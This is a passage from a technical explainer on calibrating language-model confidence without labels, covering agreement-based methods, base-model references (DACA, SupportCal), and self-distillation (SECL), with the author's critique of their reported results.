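$$\bigl|E[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|E[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|E[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

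The theorem controls the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between accuracy and consistency among answers with the same confidence, and measuring it requires labels.

A staircase fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. When the researchers fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, the version based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw token probabilities. The version with the trained classifier had an ECE of 0.095.

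Labels played little part in choosing the settings, which were the same for every model and dataset. The researchers did use labels to pick the best of ten prompts for stated confidence, but this helped a competing method. But agreement is informative only because earlier training made these models' common answers more likely to be right.

### The same wrong answer every time

All these methods fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a model always gives the same right answer to 600 of 1,000 questions and the same wrong answer to another 200. On the remaining 200, it gives the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. Two responses disagree on 100 questions on average, so the estimated error rate is 10%. The true rate is 30%, and the 200 consistent errors account for the difference. On the 800 questions with perfect agreement, semantic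 entropy is zero and binary agreement implies a confidence of 1, but accuracy is 75%.

More samples don't help, because the hundredth response is the same as the first, and neither does a second network that shares the mistake.

Agreement between responses seems to be less well calibrated on factual questions than on mathematics. In the tests by Zollo and colleagues, agreement with 100 further responses had an average ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions. One plausible reason is that calculation errors tend to produce many different wrong numbers, whereas a false belief produces the same wrong name each time.

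### A base model as the reference

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* uses this to calibrate post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. Its method, DACA, picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's.

At the best temperature $T$, the average logit under the two sets of probabilities is the same:

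$$\sum_n \sum_k b_{nk}\, z_{nk} = \sum_n \sum_k p_{nk}(T)\, z_{nk}$$

Here $z_{nk}$ is the post-trained model's logit for option $k$ of question $n$, $p_{nk}(T)$ is its rescaled probability, and $b_{nk}$ is the base model's probability. This is the condition for ordinary temperature scaling, except that the base model's probabilities replace the true answers. In the earlier example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the labels gave an average of 2.3 and a temperature of 1.56. A base model that gave those options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would also give an average of 2.3, and so the same temperature, without any labels.

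The fit goes wrong when the two models prefer different options. If the base model gave the same three options probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the left side would be 1.2. The right side approaches the plain average of the logits, 1.33, as the temperature goes to infinity, but can't fall below it. The fit would therefore raise the temperature without limit, making the post-trained model underconfident even if its choice was right. To avoid this, DACA leaves out every question on which the models disagree.

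In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards too much. Across the models they examined, the median share of questions with disagreement was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA. They keep these questions but give each a weight between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they divide the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice by its probability for the answer it rates most probable. They compute the same ratio for one or more other base models and multiply the first ratio by the average of the others. For example, if the base model's two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, the first ratio is 0.6, and if the other ratios average 0.5, the question's weight is 0.3. They also prove that a finite best temperature exists exactly when the weighted average on the left side exceeds the plain average of the logits.

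| | Models | ECE before | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MathQA | 7 | 26.4% | 7.8% | 5.7% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using a base model at all, and the weights add about two percentage points. On MathQA, averaging each model's predictions over different orders of the answer options, without a base model, gave a lower ECE than SupportCal for three of the seven models.

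Labels influenced the design of SupportCal. Luo and colleagues had found that ECE was lowest when they added back about half of the questions with disagreement at full weight. They needed labels to measure ECE, and they tested the finished method on the same two datasets. The additional base models may also contain information that the target's own base model lacks. Gemma 3 4B was the smallest model tested on MedMCQA, and the largest base model available to help calibrate it was at least twice its size. Its ECE fell the most, from 9.2% with DACA to 2.9% with SupportCal, but one model isn't enough evidence to tell whether stronger base models caused this.

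### Letting the base model read the answer

Both methods need a fixed list of options. For open-ended questions, Tan and colleagues give the post-trained model's answer to its base model and average the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. To avoid running a second model each time, they also train a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities. Training the map requires questions and both models' internal states, but no correct answers.

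The table shows ECEs for two of their five datasets. The last column is temperature scaling fitted with labels.

| Dataset and model | Own token probabilities | Base model reads the answer | Linear map | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
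| SQuAD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD, Olmo 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

On TriviaQA, the base model is nearly as good a reference as the labels, but on SQuAD it removes only about half of the error. This may be partly because the method computes confidence by averaging token probabilities. Suppose a model splits "Canberra" into three tokens, and the base model gives the first a probability of 0.4 and the other two a probability of 1, because nothing else could follow. The average is 0.8, but the base model's probability for the whole answer is 0.4. The earlier explanation of why base models are calibrated is about how often they give answers with a certain meaning, so it doesn't imply that this average should match accuracy.

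The method assumes that the base model's probabilities reflect whether the post-trained model's answer is right. This assumption fails for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues had five Qwen3 base models score the answers of their post-trained versions. On GSM8K, a root-mean-square version of the ECE was 0.81 without the reasoning and 0.40 with it, compared with 0.04 for agreement among 100 responses. The post-trained models get about 91% of these problems right, so an error of 0.81 means that the base models gave very low probabilities to mostly correct answers. With the reasoning included, the average AUROC was 0.385, so the base models tended to score wrong responses higher than right ones. A calibrated base model's probabilities reflect roughly how likely its own answer is to be right, so they are a poor guide to an answer that depends on long reasoning the base model could not have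 produced.

The methods in this group get their signal of correctness from pretraining, where every token of text served as a label. They transfer what the base model learned from that signal to a model that has partly lost it.

### The model's judgement as a teacher

A model's P(True), its estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, can be better calibrated than the confidence it states. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses P(True) to train the model's stated confidence. The method, SECL, updates the model during use as questions arrive.

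Models tend to call any plausible answer true, so SECL compares the answer with alternatives. These are the other options of a multiple-choice question, or four wrong answers that the model makes up. The teacher's confidence in answer $a$ is

$$\frac{P_a^{1/\tau}}{P_a^{1/\tau} + \sum_j P_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $P_a$ is the P(True) of the answer, the $P_j$ are those of the alternatives, and $\tau$ is an adjustable temperature. If the answer gets 0.9 and the alternatives get 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the teacher's confidence at $\tau = 1$ is 0.9/2.0, or 0.45. (This is the formula in the paper's appendix. The one in its main text could never exceed about 0.51 with four alternatives and the temperature used for the smaller Llama model, which doesn't fit the reported results.)

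The model outputs its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a range of ten percentage points. SECL averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities, and trains a LoRA adapter to move the result towards the teacher's confidence by at most 0.075 at a time. If the model's confidence is 0.9 and the teacher's is 0.3, the target is 0.825. The teacher is the original model without the adapter, so it doesn't drift. To save computation, SECL trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the model's output entropy suggests a new kind of question.

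Four small models answered 2,000 questions, starting with mathematics and moving on to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The last column of the table is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the model's overall accuracy.

| Model | ECE: before | Teacher | After | AUROC: before | Teacher | After | Brier: after | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
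| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

Hedna and colleagues stress that the trained models have a lower ECE than their teacher. But the models rank answers worse than the teacher does, and three of the four rank them worse than they did before training. Their Brier scores are close to the constant forecaster's, except for Phi's, which is clearly worse. Training removed much of the overconfidence but did little to make the models' confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

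SECL assumes that P(True) is a better signal than the model's stated confidence, which isn't true of every model. For Qwen2.5 3B, P(True) had an ECE of 0.257 at best, against 0.247 for stated confidence, so it was not a better training target. The order of the questions also matters. Reversing it raised the larger Llama model's ECE after training from 0.083 to 0.189. Doubling the number of questions left Phi with an ECE of 0.259, worse than the 0.192 it had without training.

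SECL updates the model without labels, but the researchers used labels to choose its settings. For each model, they used the value of $\tau$ that gave the teacher the lowest ECE among the five they report, and computing ECE requires labels. For the smaller Llama model, the teacher's ECE ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on $\tau$, and at the worst setting the teacher was worse calibrated than the confidence the model already stated. The teacher's ECEs at the chosen settings match those in the main results, which suggests that the researchers tuned $\tau$ on the test questions. Even a single number chosen this way is a signal of correctness, as the temperature is in temperature scaling. Finding out that Qwen is unsuitable also requires labels.

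### Training on the model's own answers

One can also train a model on its own answers. If the answers are sampled at a temperature of 1 and the loss is log loss, this should not change the model on average, just as fitting a temperature to labels drawn from a network's own probabilities leaves the network unchanged.

Training a model on its own samples makes it more confident if the samples are drawn at a lower temperature or only the most common answer is kept. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and is then trained to match its own samples at a temperature of 0.5. Its probabilities become proportional to $0.6^2$ and $0.4^2$, so the first answer rises to 0.69. Two more rounds take it to 0.84 and then 0.96. If the first answer is right on 60% of such questions and the second on the other 40%, the model's confidence starts out calibrated and ends up far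 too high. The accuracy of a single sampled answer still rises from 52% to 59%, because the model now gives its better guess almost every time, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the loss of calibration.

Rewarding agreement has the same effect. If a model earns a point whenever two of its responses agree, its expected reward is the sum of the squared probabilities of its answers, which is highest when it always gives the same answer. This reward favours whichever answer is already the most common, whereas a reward for right answers favours the one most likely to be right.

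A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this. Take the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train accurate confidence, and replace correctness with agreement. If $s$ is the chance that a second response agrees with the model's answer, and $q$ is the confidence it states, the expected reward is

$$s^2 - (q - s)^2$$

If the model's consistency $s$ is fixed, the reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $s$, so the model learns to state its consistency. But training can also raise $s$. A model that always gives the same answer with 100% confidence gets the highest possible reward, even if the answer is wrong. If the reward depended on correctness, this strategy would work only when the answer was right, because the model can't change which answer is right. Binary agreement avoids the problem by leaving the answering model unchanged, so training can't raise $s$.

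Hedna and colleagues tried consistency as the teacher in SECL. For the smaller Llama model, they replaced P(True) with the agreement among ten sampled answers and kept everything else the same. The ECE rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without training and 0.050 with P(True). They conclude that the model faithfully learned its teacher's overconfidence, but the teacher's own ECE was only 0.093, so a faithful copy would have had a much lower ECE. Overconfidence also can't explain all of the error. The model could state a confidence of at most 0.95 and its accuracy was 56.4%, so overconfidence alone would give an ECE of at most 0.386. Some of its confidences must have been too low. The result shows that training on a reasonably calibrated signal can make calibration much worse, but not that consistency is a bad signal, since it worked well when Zollo and colleagues fitted it to a frozen model.
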